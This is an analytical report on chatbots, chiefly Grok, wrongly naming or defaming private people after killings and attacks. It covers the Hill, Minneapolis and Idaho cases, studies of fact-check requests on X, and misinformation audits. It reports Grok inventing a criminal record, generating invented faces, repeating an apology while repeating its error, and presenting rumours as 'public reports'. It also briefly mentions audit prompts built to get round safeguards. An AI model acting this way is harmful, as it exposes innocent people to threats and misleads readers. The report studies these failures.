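Grok included the account's handle in its answer, so it had the information needed to look up the account. Several signals might have made a careful reader suspicious, though none is reliable alone.

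| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | The account appeared only recently | Honest people open new accounts, and trolls can use old ones |
| Posting history | A run of provocations with no ordinary life around it | Owners can delete posts or build up a dull history first |
| Paid badge | Somebody pays X for a subscription | A subscription does not show that the name or photograph is real |
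| Parody label | The owner says that the identity is a joke | A troll who wants people to believe the posts will leave it off |
| Reverse image search | The photograph appeared earlier under another name | New, altered or generated pictures may return nothing |

Badges and large followings have misled people before. In Strick's *Unmasking the fake MAGA accounts*, the Centre for Information Resilience, a group that investigates online deception, describes a network of accounts that used photographs, some of them altered, of European fashion influencers to pose as young American women. One persona, "Eva", had more than 8,000 followers on X. Ynet's *Social media accounts use stolen photos of European women* reports that the network used stolen pictures of at least 17 women and that the fake accounts carried blue check marks. A chatbot that trusted badges would have rated these accounts above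 an honest new user without one.

Reverse image search was probably the most useful check in the Steinberg case. Searching the profile photograph might have led to the woman whose picture the account had taken, and searching the screenshot led NBC News to the old video. The video's age showed only that the clip was not a reaction to the floods, since a woman filmed in 2021 could still have written something cruel in 2025. The name tag was stronger evidence against the identification, and reading it meant going back to the video.

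Non-specialists could have known all of this. On 7 July, the day before Grok's answer, Abels (2025) advised PolitiFact's readers to check which account was sharing a flood video and when, because people were passing off footage of older disasters as new.

No public evidence shows that Grok made any of these checks before it answered. xAI offered developers a user search in 2026, but that does not show that the public account looked anyone up in July 2025. The closest thing to a source check on record is the requirement that politically incorrect claims be "well substantiated", which left the model to decide what counted as substantiation.

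xAI's repairs dealt with other problems. The company removed the old code, reworked the system around it, published the new system prompt and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. A filter for hate speech would catch the remark about the surname. It would have no reason to stop a civil sentence stating that the woman in the picture was Cindy Steinberg and that she had welcomed the deaths of children, although that was the part that accused a stranger.

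### What a single case can support

The Steinberg case shows that the whole sequence can happen outside a laboratory. Within four days of the floods, Grok, a widely used chatbot, had turned a troll's remarks into a public accusation against a woman in an unrelated picture. Pointing out the error did not reliably stop Grok from repeating it. To find out which post or instruction led to the accusation, researchers would need xAI's logs, or the old system and many repeated trials. According to the article in the AI Incident Database, Grok's answers to the same prompt vary, which makes it hard to attribute any one reply to a single cue.

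We can't estimate from this case how often Grok names the wrong person. The letter from Congress describes Grok repeating an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, but that figure counts uses of the trope in one episode, not people falsely accused. Calculating a rate would require the number of wrong identifications and the number of times users asked Grok who somebody was. The episode also took place under instructions that xAI says were live for 16 hours, on a model it replaced the next day. Czopek judged at the time that the underlying factors, which were the training material and the way xAI instructs the model, seemed likely to persist in Grok 4, but we can't determine that from one episode on Grok 3.

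The way this case came to light makes such cases even harder to count. Reporters investigated the screenshot because Grok had insulted Jewish people and praised Hitler. If Grok had named the wrong woman without those remarks, the reply would probably have gone unnoticed, and hardly anyone would have looked for the video.

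## People wrongly named after killings and attacks

In June 2026 Grok again falsely accused a woman, and this time the accusation itself made the news. Grok named Christi Hill, a former police officer, and one of her former colleagues as officers in footage of a dying student's arrest in Southampton, England. Hill had left the force 20 months before the student's death, and neither she nor her colleague took part in the arrest.

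### An old photograph and a new video

On 3 December 2025, Vickrum Digwa stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old first-year university student. Digwa lied to the police, saying that Nowak had racially abused him, and the officers who arrived put Nowak in handcuffs. Nowak told them several times that he had stab wounds. One officer answered, "I don't think you have, mate." Nowak died shortly after midnight.

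A court sentenced Digwa to life imprisonment on Monday 1 June 2026, and that night the Hampshire force released a few minutes of footage from an officer's body camera. Michigan Public's *In Britain, video of a dying teen handcuffed by police sparks outrage* (2026) describes the anger and violent riots that followed. The force did not identify the officers. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), was still investigating the arrest. According to its *Statement regarding our investigation into contact Hampshire and Isle of Wight officers* (2026), it was treating the officers as witnesses for the time being.

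People online came up with names of their own. An old photograph showed Hill beside a colleague at what looked like an awards event. According to Tomlinson (2026), in *'Absolute onslaught!' Misidentified police officer in Henry Nowak case*, the picture circulated first, and people then began to claim that the pair had arrested Nowak. *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, traces the pictures to old articles about nominations for police bravery awards, apparently published by the Hampshire Police Federation, the force's staff association. The federation later confirmed to Full Fact that neither person was involved.

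Hill described the next few hours in the Full Fact interview *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*. At first she saw one or two derogatory comments and wasn't very bothered. Four or five hours later, thousands of people were posting about her. Anyone who searched for her name at certain points would have read that she was a murderer or had stood by and watched somebody die.

Grok gave the same false answer in a post that Sky News quoted in a report carried by Q Radio. Citing public "reports and identifications in the Henry Nowak bodycam footage", the post named Hill as a police constable and also named a second officer. It said a third officer was unidentified.

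The police had named nobody, so these "public reports" were probably posts by people who were guessing. Grok's wording made them sound like press coverage, much as the false post in Boston presented a resemblance as a police announcement. The remark about the third officer may have made things worse, because it looks like caution and a reader could easily assume that the first two names had passed some test.

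Hill received death threats and other threats of extreme violence, and people tried to find her family. The police moved her to a safe location. She told GB News on the evening of 3 June that she had asked the force to state, using her name and if necessary her photograph, that she had nothing to do with the arrest. She said she got nothing in return. In its public statement, which Sky News reproduced, the force said only that an officer unrelated to the case "has been misidentified online and subject to death threats".

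That description fits a man whom the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, had already mentioned in Parliament. In *Home Secretary response to Henry Nowak case*, Mahmood said that he had relocated to protect himself and his family. She did not name him, and it is unclear whether he was the colleague in Hill's photograph. She began speaking at 13.40, less than a day after the footage came out (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026). On the same day the Police Federation (2026) condemned calls for vigilante justice and the publication of officers' home addresses.

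Grok then posted an apology on X, admitting the error and taking responsibility for the distress. The Independent's *Former police officer moves to safe house after Grok falsely linked her* (2026), a summary of the case, mentions the apology. Its time stamp corresponds to about 11 p.m. on 3 June in Britain, so the apology came within about two days of the footage. The false post appeared to have gone by the next morning, when V2 Radio's *Ex-police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* (2026) carried the Sky News report.

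An apology from a chatbot doesn't show that anyone at the company has looked into the error. Grok can write one whenever a user complains, and in the Steinberg case it wrote that it had made a mistake and then kept repeating the mistake. Full Fact asked X for comment and got no reply. xAI has not told the people who asked whether it changed anything after Hill's complaint.

### Whether the posts or Grok came first

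In Hill's account, the social media posts came first. In the LinkedIn statement where she first defended herself, she complained that her name and image had circulated on social media, "and now by AI platforms such as Grok". Tomlinson also describes the photograph first, and then people making the claim. Grok's wording suggests the same order, since it presented the names as other people's identifications.

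Most likely people made the false identification and Grok repeated it, but the evidence is not conclusive. A model can cite "public reports" that do not exist, and Hill would not have seen a private answer that Grok gave to somebody who then posted the names. Still, the old photograph is hard to explain if Grok started the rumour. Somebody had to find it and decide that it showed the officers in the video, and several accounts of the case agree that it was there at the beginning.

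It is much less clear whether Grok's answer came before or after the jump from a few comments to thousands. An earlier answer may have helped cause the jump by giving doubtful readers what looked like confirmation, while a later one would have come when most of the damage was already under way. For the Boston student, researchers were able to count false tweets in ten-minute intervals and see which post came just before the surge. Nobody has published such a count for Hill, the time of Grok's first answer, or the number of people who saw it.

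Hill told Full Fact that she worried about people using Grok as a "fact-checking tool", and a late answer probably does its harm when people use it this way. A reader who has seen the name in forty angry posts may still hesitate to believe it, and ask Grok in a sincere attempt to check. If Grok bases its answer on the same posts, the reader comes away more confident without having learned anything new. The false claim was also on Facebook, where Full Fact rated it under the platform's fact-checking scheme, so people could see it without using Grok.

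Hill left in April 2024 and Nowak died in December 2025, so, as Hill put it, her involvement was impossible. A chatbot could have used these dates to catch the error only if it knew when she left, which an old article about a bravery award would not have mentioned. The article could still show that the photograph came from another occasion and was not evidence about Nowak's death.

### A generated face in Minneapolis

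In the Minneapolis case, Grok itself produced the evidence. On 7 January 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, a 37-year-old American, as she started to drive away from agents who had approached her car. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the agent wore a mask throughout, and people wanted to know who he was.

Some X users uploaded frames from the video and asked Grok to remove the mask. Tuquero (2026) reports in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that Grok did so and invented the missing part of the face. In one widely shared version the man pointed with one hand and held a phone in the other, while in others he was smiling or had both hands on the phone. It is unclear which accounts first shared the viral pictures, so the link between Grok and any particular copy is an inference. However, Brumfiel (2026) also concludes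 in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* that the circulating image appeared to come from Grok.

A mask hides the mouth, the chin and much of the cheeks, so many different faces would fit the visible eyes and forehead. An image model fills in the hidden parts with plausible features based on the faces in its training data. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press, in a fact check republished by MTSU, that such reconstruction "is not consistently reliable" even under considerably better conditions. Brumfiel quotes Farid warning that the enhanced picture may look clear and still contain invented detail. That clarity can mislead viewers, who would more easily recognize a blurred image as a guess.

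By that evening, people had attached a name to the picture and were falsely calling the agent "Steve Grove" or "Steven Grove". One Facebook post, reproduced in Lead Stories' *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (2026), combined the name with a generated face and urged readers to contact the local prosecutor and demand charges. Neither Lead Stories nor Brumfiel could find out where the name came from.

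The false identification affected at least two real men. One was Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. Grove told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota and did not work for ICE; he had retired from the Army National Guard in 2023. Misbar (2026) reports that he woke the morning after the shooting to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, which left him with one fewer place to respond. The other man was Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The newspaper had to announce that the agent had no known affiliation with it.

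Tuquero notes that the gun shop owner resembles the man in the generated pictures. The false name could have arisen in two ways, and Grok would be responsible for different things in each. Somebody may have searched for a match to the invented face and found Grove, in which case Grok's picture led to the false name. Or the name may have come from elsewhere, perhaps from confusion over the publisher, and people who looked it up then noticed a likeness. A plausible male face will resemble many men, so the likeness alone can't show which happened.

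Grok should have refused these requests, because users were asking for something that no source could supply. Better judgement about sources would not have prevented any of this, whereas in Hill's case Grok needed to doubt the posts it was reading. Warnings about the pictures came out quickly. The Minnesota Star Tribune published *Watch out for AI fakes and misinformation* (2026) on the evening of 8 January. Neither Tuquero nor Sky News says which version of Grok drew the face or which version named Hill, so it is unclear whether the same model did both.

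### An invented record in Idaho

On 29 June 2025 a gunman killed two firefighters and injured a third in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho. The police found the suspect, a 20-year-old man, dead near a firearm. Grok got his past wrong, although as far as anyone knows the police had identified the right man.

On 30 June 2025, when Grok 3 was the current model, an X user posted screenshots of a Grok answer about a shooting suspect. *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* (Tuquero, 2025) lists the answer's claims. Roley had supposedly attacked a woman with a knife in 2024, been charged with felony assault and pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. He had supposedly threatened his family, who reported him to the authorities, and a court had ordered him to stay away from them. Other accounts repeated the claims, and one post reached 1.8 million views.

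PolitiFact rated the claims false. The county sheriff's office ran a national check and found no adult criminal record, and officials in the part of Arizona where the suspect used to live found no cases either. Local police had dealt with him five times over minor matters, all trespassing or welfare checks, and the sheriff said that relatives had not requested any of the checks. One officer pointed out that courts sometimes seal juvenile records, but sealed records could not account for Grok's claims, because the suspect was 20 in June 2025 and was therefore an adult throughout 2024.

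Grok's answer looks like a fabrication. PolitiFact found no news report or court case behind it, though its search could have missed an obscure post on X, so Grok may have repeated some of the claims from one. According to the Arizona Republic, divorce records from 2015 show that a court had ordered the suspect's father to stay away from him and his mother. Grok might have found some version of this and reversed the roles, making the son the threat. However, the newspaper's article is dated 1 July, the day after the screenshots, so Grok would have needed an earlier source. There is no similar possible source for the claims about a knife attack and a guilty plea.

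The detail probably made the answer convincing. It gave a year, a weapon, a charge and a plea, as a court file might, rather than a vague remark like "he had been in trouble before", which people make after any shooting. The screenshots then spread these details outside the thread where Grok had written them, so someone who saw a later post could not easily ask Grok where they came from.

Grok invented convictions for a dead man suspected of murder, as well as reports by his family that he had made threats. The false record also involved living people, because readers who believed it might reasonably have asked why nobody acted, and blamed the authorities or the relatives.

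### How the cases differ

| Case | Origin of the false claim | What Grok added | Harm | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, June 2025 | Probably Grok itself | An arrest, a guilty plea and a no-contact order | False criminal record for a dead suspect; one post had 1.8 million views | Sheriff reported no record on the day the screenshots appeared; PolitiFact's check followed a day later |
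| Minneapolis, January 2026 | Unknown for the name; users' requests to Grok for at least some of the faces | An invented face | Accusations against two uninvolved men, one of whom lost his Facebook account | About a day, through PolitiFact and the Star Tribune |
| Southampton, June 2026 | Probably posts using an old award photograph | A public answer that cited "public reports" | Death threats; Hill moved to a safe house | Grok's apology came about two days after the footage |

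The times in the last column are rough, and they aren't all measured the same way. The corrections came from sources as different as the sheriff, a newspaper and the chatbot itself, and the time is counted from the shooting in one case and from the release of a video in another. Each time ends when a correction first appeared, which may be long before the people making threats saw it, if they ever did.

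The known harm was worst in Hill's case, where Grok contributed the least new material. It invented a whole criminal history in Idaho and a face in Minneapolis, but it probably added no more than a confident sentence to an existing rumour about Hill. How much harm a false answer does seems to depend heavily on whether a crowd is ready to act on it. Hill was alive and could be found by name, and she was accused of helping to cause a death that had brought rioters onto the streets.

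The cases also need different fixes. Checking answers against the retrieved posts could have caught the Idaho claims, if no post supported them, but not the claim about Hill. A rule against drawing hidden faces would have kept the faces Grok invented out of the Minneapolis rumour, but it would not have helped Hill, whose photograph was genuine.

### What official silence leaves open

In two of the cases, the authorities knew the right names and withheld them. A Homeland Security official told PolitiFact, "We are not going to expose the name of this officer." The Hampshire force did not say who had arrested Nowak while the watchdog investigated. Both had an obvious reason, given what was happening to people mistaken for the officers.

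But when police don't release names, many people ask a question that no reliable page answers. In Boston, the false tweets nearly stopped within hours of the FBI naming the real suspects. Hampshire police gave no real names to replace the false ones, and a chatbot that searched for the officers would have found mainly guesses. Grok could still have said that the police had not named the officers, which was true throughout and required no further information.

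A police force can also clear people without naming those involved. This risks identifying them if the people it clears were on duty, because ruling out ten members of a shift of twelve points to the other two. There was very little risk of this in Hill's case, because saying that she had left the force in April 2024 would have given no clue about who was working in December 2025. The force may have had other reasons to refuse her request, such as not wanting to spread her name further, but thousands of people were already spreading it by then.

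Its general warning did little to help Hill, because a search for her name would probably have missed it. Mahmood's statement called the misidentified officer "he", so even a careful reader would have had no reason to think it cleared a woman. Hill's LinkedIn post and Full Fact's article were far more useful to anyone who looked her up, because they put her name next to the denial.

Reporters in Minneapolis found a better way to identify the agent. Two senior officials had mentioned that a car dragged him in June of the previous year. Those details matched a federal court filing that named an officer, and by 8 January several news outlets had published that name. The outlets relied on a document that anyone could check, while the people accusing Grove had a name of unknown origin and a picture that showed no real person.

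However, silence can't be the whole explanation. Grok's version of the Idaho case spread even though the public knew the suspect's name and the sheriff said at a press briefing on 30 June that his office had found no criminal history.

### Which cases reach reporters

These cases are on record partly because they all followed killings that were national news. Fact-checkers were already looking at posts about the Idaho shooting when they found one with 1.8 million views. Hill published a statement, which national and local newspapers reported. Grove wrote about his experience on his shop's page and answered reporters' questions. Someone who preferred to stay quiet, or who never learned that Grok had named them, would have left no such record.

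Collections of incidents have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database's entry on Minneapolis, *Incident 1334*, is based on a single news report, Brumfiel's for NPR. If NPR had not covered the pictures, the database might have had no entry, however many people had shared them. The forty posts accusing Nora Tellwright over a traffic accident would be unlikely to lead to an entry.

A count of known cases is therefore little help in estimating how often chatbots name the wrong person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporters publish three cases in a year. Grok may have wrongly named 30 people, with reporters learning of one in ten, or 3,000 people, with reporters learning of one in a thousand. The reports also don't show how often Grok got the question right. Other users may have asked who arrested Nowak and been told that nobody knew, but that reply would not have made a news story.

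The published cases are probably also worse than the typical one, because death threats or a move to a safe house attract more coverage than a few unpleasant messages. The reports therefore probably undercount the people chatbots wrongly name and overstate the average harm to them. They also overrepresent Grok, whose public replies reporters can see, relative to chatbots that answer mostly in private.

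## What the records of public requests to Grok show

Public threads on X contain some of the information that press reports leave out. Three teams have collected large numbers of requests to Grok and its replies, dating from February 2025 to February 2026, to study how people use Grok and how it compares with other ways of checking claims. None set out to count false accusations, so their results are only indirectly relevant to people like Nora Tellwright.

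### Who asks, and what they ask for

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tried to collect every English-language fact-check request that users made to Grok or Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Grok 3 was the current model until 9 July and Grok 4 after that. A February 2026 version of the paper counted 1,671,841 requests. The latest version, from September 2026, is retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and adds Lin and Pennycook as authors. Its count is 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*. That is the figure to use, although press articles still quote older ones.

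In the February version, fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Bobek and colleagues found a higher share, 17.8%, in their 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. They sampled requests of every kind in every language and used a language model, Gemma 3, to sort them by purpose. The model's labels matched those of two research assistants fairly well on 500 exchanges. The different dates, languages and definitions probably explain much of the gap.

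Rand's summary of the earlier version said that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked for checks on posts by Republicans more often than on posts by Democrats, and both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. In the sample that Bobek and colleagues collected, 76.8% of users had asked Grok only one question, so most had little experience of its answers.

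Only 0.4% of the requests in that sample, or roughly 700 exchanges, were harassment. This share is a poor measure of the danger to accused people because the researchers sorted requests by purpose. Their examples of harassment include "Define woke for this idiot". The stranger who asked Grok who had hit the cyclist was making an information request, the largest category at 36.6%. His question was polite and probably sincere, but Grok's answer led to threats against a dental practice.

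### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault's team hired three professional fact-checkers to judge the chatbots' answers. They rated 188 posts as false, uncertain or true, all of which both Grok and Perplexity had already answered. In the September version, Grok 3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With only 188 posts, the 1.4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

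The February version used 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less often than they agreed with each other (64.0%). The gap has since narrowed by about eight points, so Grok now agrees with the fact-checkers about as often as they agree with each other. More of that change came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other (down 4.7 points) than from Grok agreeing more with them (up 3.4 points).

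A chatbot's rate of agreement with professionals also doesn't measure its accuracy. If two professionals rate four posts in ten differently, at least one of them is wrong on those posts, or the posts have no clear answer. A chatbot that agrees with them 58% of the time could therefore be right more or less often than that.

The middle category, "uncertain", matters most for accusations. In the first hours after the crash, it would have been the right rating for a post naming Tellwright, since nobody had produced any evidence. If a fact-checker chose "uncertain" and Grok chose "true", this would count as one disagreement in the agreement rate, the same as a dispute over a budget figure.

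Some figures from earlier versions show the direction of the errors. The news article *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* reports that the two chatbots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. An accused person has most reason to fear this kind of error, because the chatbot confirms a post that others have disputed. In the February version, the chatbots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Whether an accusation was rated true or false could therefore depend on which chatbot a user tagged.

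The model and its set-up matter too. According to Rand, Grok 4, accessed through xAI's service for developers, agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time on the same 100 posts, as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. It may have done better than the public account because it was a newer model, or because instructions and short replies limited the public account.

### Whether the answers change beliefs

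The February version also reported a preregistered experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Fact-checks from the chatbots made participants' beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Grok's replies on X always show its name. But people who tag Grok have chosen to ask it, so they probably trust it more than the average survey participant does. Their friends and followers may be less willing to believe Grok.

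For an accused person, it matters more whether people also believe Grok when it is wrong. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested this with their own chatbot, which ran on GPT 5.1 and searched the web. In the first experiment, 412 people rated how much they trusted eight political headlines. They then checked four with a version that searched left-leaning news outlets and four with a version that searched right-leaning ones, and rated all eight again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose which version to use. Correct answers moved people's trust in the right direction, even when the chatbot's political leaning differed from their own, but wrong and inconclusive answers also changed their trust.

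He and colleagues didn't test accusations, and their participants had to consult the chatbot before rating a headline again, which may have given its answers more influence than they would have in a feed. But people come to political headlines with opinions that can make them doubt a wrong answer. Hardly any of the strangers reading about the cyclist had heard of Tellwright, so they had no opinion of her that could make them doubt Grok.

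### Grok and Community Notes on the same posts

Two of the teams compared Grok with Community Notes, the obvious alternative on X. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of the replies in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". That gave them 47,899 requests. They dropped requests about deleted posts, and about posts that were themselves replies, because volunteers rarely write notes on replies. This left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. They do not say which version of Grok answered.

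| Measure | Bobek and colleagues, March to May 2025 | Wack and Warren, January and February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from request to Grok's reply | 2.68 minutes | 59 seconds |
| Posts users asked Grok to verify that had any note, displayed or not | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Posts users asked Grok to verify that had a displayed note | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Median wait for the first displayed note | 21 hours after the post | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |
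| Posts with a displayed note where users had asked Grok first | 85.7% | 94.3% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. The three rows on timing in the first column cover requests of every kind, and some of the apparent growth in notes comes from leaving out replies. With replies included, Wack and Warren's 3.3% falls to 2.8%. But these problems are small compared with the difference between the two systems. Grok typically answers within a minute or so, while most posts never get a displayed note, and those that do usually get it hours later.

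Volunteers also tend to write notes on popular posts. Wack and Warren divided the posts into fifths by number of likes. Notes were displayed on 6.2% of posts in the top fifth, where the median post had 36,039 likes, and on 0.1% in the bottom fifth, where the median was 161. The first post naming Tellwright came from an account with a few dozen followers and would have ranked near the bottom even of the lowest fifth. People also make accusations in replies, and only one of the 5,384 replies in the data had a displayed note.

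A displayed note has two advantages over Grok's answer. Every later reader of the accusing post can see the note, whereas few people see the typical Grok reply. Raters must also approve a note before it appears, which is a large part of why notes take so long, while Grok's answer needs no approval.

Grok and the volunteers who write notes on posts sometimes contradict each other. Wack and Warren found 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true. Another language model, Claude, read the notes and classed 98 of them as saying that the post's central claim was false. No person checked Claude's sorting, and the notes may sometimes have been wrong. Readers could have seen the disagreement in these cases only because somebody had written a note, and most posts had none.

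Grok may also be reducing the number of Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou that used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project Community Notes activity without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. Other changes during that period could explain some of the drop, and Renault's team, who saw a similar fall in notes, did not claim that Grok had caused it. Software now also writes some of the notes, which makes later trends harder to interpret.

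### What Grok's answers offer as evidence

Grok's speed matters more because most of its answers in Wack and Warren's sample gave readers no specific source to check. Claude sorted the answers by the sources they gave. It classed 30.4% as naming a source or including a link, 59.8% as referring vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% as giving a verdict without support. These shares are approximate because Wack and Warren had people check Claude's coding of Grok's verdicts but report no similar check on sources.

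Grok's false answer about Christi Hill, which cited "public reports", would have been among the majority of answers that cited sources vaguely. Naming a source helps only if the source supports the answer, which audits of citations can check.

Wack and Warren also asked Perplexity's model to judge a sample of the posts independently. Among posts where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. These rates are much higher than the agreement with professional fact-checkers, but Wack and Warren warn that two models can make the same mistake. That seems quite likely with an accusation like the one against Tellwright, since both models would probably find the same copied posts.

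### The case for asking Grok

People want claims checked for them, and Grok does this on a far larger scale than volunteers or professionals. Wack and Warren's data contain about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true and the rest false, so it does not simply agree with whatever users show it. Many of the "true" verdicts will have reassured people who had doubted something accurate.

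A good answer could also help the accused. If Grok had told the stranger that the police had not named anyone and that the claim came from one unsupported post, he would have known within a minute or so. On the usual timetable, a note would not have been displayed until the next day, if at all. Bobek and colleagues found that users typically ask Grok to verify a post about six hours after it appears. Zubiaga and colleagues found that false rumours often take much longer than that to settle, so many people probably ask while a rumour is still unsettled, when a careful answer would help most.

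Grok also has the least information while events are still unfolding. Martel, a researcher quoted in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking*, thinks AI can help with "well debunked conspiracy theories or often repeated myths" but finds its use in unfolding events troubling. In one example the article takes from Al Jazeera, Grok falsely blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash.

In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) writes that Grok "may be more right than wrong at scale" but strongly advises against relying on it for a single check of breaking news. Elon Musk, by contrast, urged users on 5 March 2026, during the war in Iran, to have Grok "fact check and ask questions about any post", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. RTÉ found that many of Grok's replies were inaccurate.

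Mantzarlis's two statements are compatible, because a tool can be right about most claims and still be dangerous on the questions where a mistake does the most harm.

### Why average accuracy says little about rare harms

Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests in a month (these numbers are invented). All but 1,000 are ordinary questions about subjects such as politics and football. Each of the other 1,000 is about a different private person whom somebody has falsely accused, and the right answer is that no evidence supports the accusation.

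Chatbot A answers 90% of the ordinary questions correctly and repeats 600 of the 1,000 accusations. Chatbot B answers 92% correctly but repeats all 1,000 accusations. We can compare the damage by counting each ordinary mistake as one unit of harm and each repeated accusation as 1,000. People will disagree about the second weight, but someone who has received death threats is unlikely to think it too high.

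| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions answered correctly | 899,100 of 999,000 | 919,080 of 999,000 |
| False accusations repeated | 600 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 89.95% | 91.91% |
| Units of harm | 699,900 | 1,079,920 |

Chatbot B is about two points more accurate than chatbot A but does about 54% more harm. Even for A, repeated accusations cause about 86% of the harm, though they are only 0.6% of all mistakes. If A stopped repeating accusations, its overall accuracy would rise from 89.95% to 90.01%, and a company that tracked only that number could easily miss the improvement.

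A small sample would probably miss the false accusations. If one request in a thousand concerns a false accusation, a random sample of 188 has about an 83% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contained none, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%, using the common rule of thumb that the upper limit, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the sample size. That rate would amount to about 25,000 of the 1,555,275 requests that Renault's team counted. The fact-checkers' 188 posts also weren't a random sample. Both chatbots had to have answered them, and users are more likely to ask two chatbots about a famous claim than about a rumour concerning a private person.

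The calculation shows only that an agreement rate of 58%, or even 95%, is compatible with very different numbers of people harmed. None of this shows that Grok repeats many false accusations, and the real number could be small.

### What the data sets leave out

None of the three studies measured false accusations against private individuals, and their methods of collecting data make such accusations hard to find afterwards. Wack and Warren searched for set phrases, so they would have included "@grok is this true?" under a post naming Tellwright but not "@grok who was the driver?", although a user asking the second question wants a name. Renault's team likewise counted requests to check a claim. Bobek and colleagues included all kinds of questions but did not assess whether Grok's answers were accurate.

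The studies' topic categories don't isolate accusations either. Bobek and colleagues found that crime was a topic in 11.9% of the exchanges they studied, or about 20,000 exchanges, but these would include discussions of court rulings, national statistics and policing. Wack and Warren assigned topics by keyword and put 1,608 posts under crime, law and safety. A post saying "The driver who hit the cyclist was Nora Tellwright" contains none of their keywords, so it would have been counted among the 12,106 posts under "other or unclear".

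Coverage of languages other than English is also limited. Renault's team counted only English requests, and Wack and Warren searched for English phrases, but more than half of the requests that Bobek and colleagues collected were in other languages. All three studies also cover only public replies.

Researchers could fill part of the gap with existing data. Wack and Warren have released the identifiers of the posts they studied, so another team could retrieve the ones still online, pick out those accusing a named private person, and compare Grok's answers with what the police or a court later established. This would be slow, because someone would have to read the posts and look into each case. The count would also be too low. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts in Wack and Warren's original sample had disappeared from public view, and when a post accuses the wrong person, its author or X has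 reason to take it down.

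## Audits of what chatbots repeat and what they cite

In an audit, testers put chosen questions to publicly available chatbots and score the answers against facts they have established beforehand. Some audits measure how often chatbots repeat falsehoods, and others check whether the sources that chatbots cite support their answers. Public threads on X, by contrast, record what users happened to ask Grok, often with no easy way to tell whether the answer was right.

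The choice of questions can decide which chatbot looks worst. The opinion site Issues & Insights (2026) reported on a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with 100 questions designed to elicit political falsehoods. On falsehoods from the right, Grok got a C and the other three got an A. On falsehoods from the left, ChatGPT and Gemini got a C, and Grok and Claude got a B.

The scoring rule affects the failure rate just as much. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to the same four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. A rule that counts only factual errors can be too lenient. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes chatbots that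 got their facts right but failed on context and judgement. An answer such as "Many people on X say the driver was Nora Tellwright" would pass a strict fact-check if many people had posted that, but it would still harm her.

### When chatbots stopped refusing

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs the best-known audits of chatbots repeating false claims. Its testers take ten false claims from the news and give every chatbot a neutral, a leading and a malicious version of each (Euronews, 2025). For Tellwright, the neutral version might be "Did Nora Tellwright hit a cyclist?" and the leading version "Why did Nora Tellwright drive away?" The malicious version, written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, might ask for a news report about her escape.

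In August 2025 NewsGuard (2025) compared ten chatbots, among them Grok and ChatGPT-5, with the results of a year earlier.

| Response to the false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rebutted it | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase to live search. Chatbots that had once cited the end date of their training data now answered from whatever they found on the web, including social media posts and sites filled with machine-written articles. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of search from that of other changes over the year. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also changed the chatbots to decline fewer prompts.

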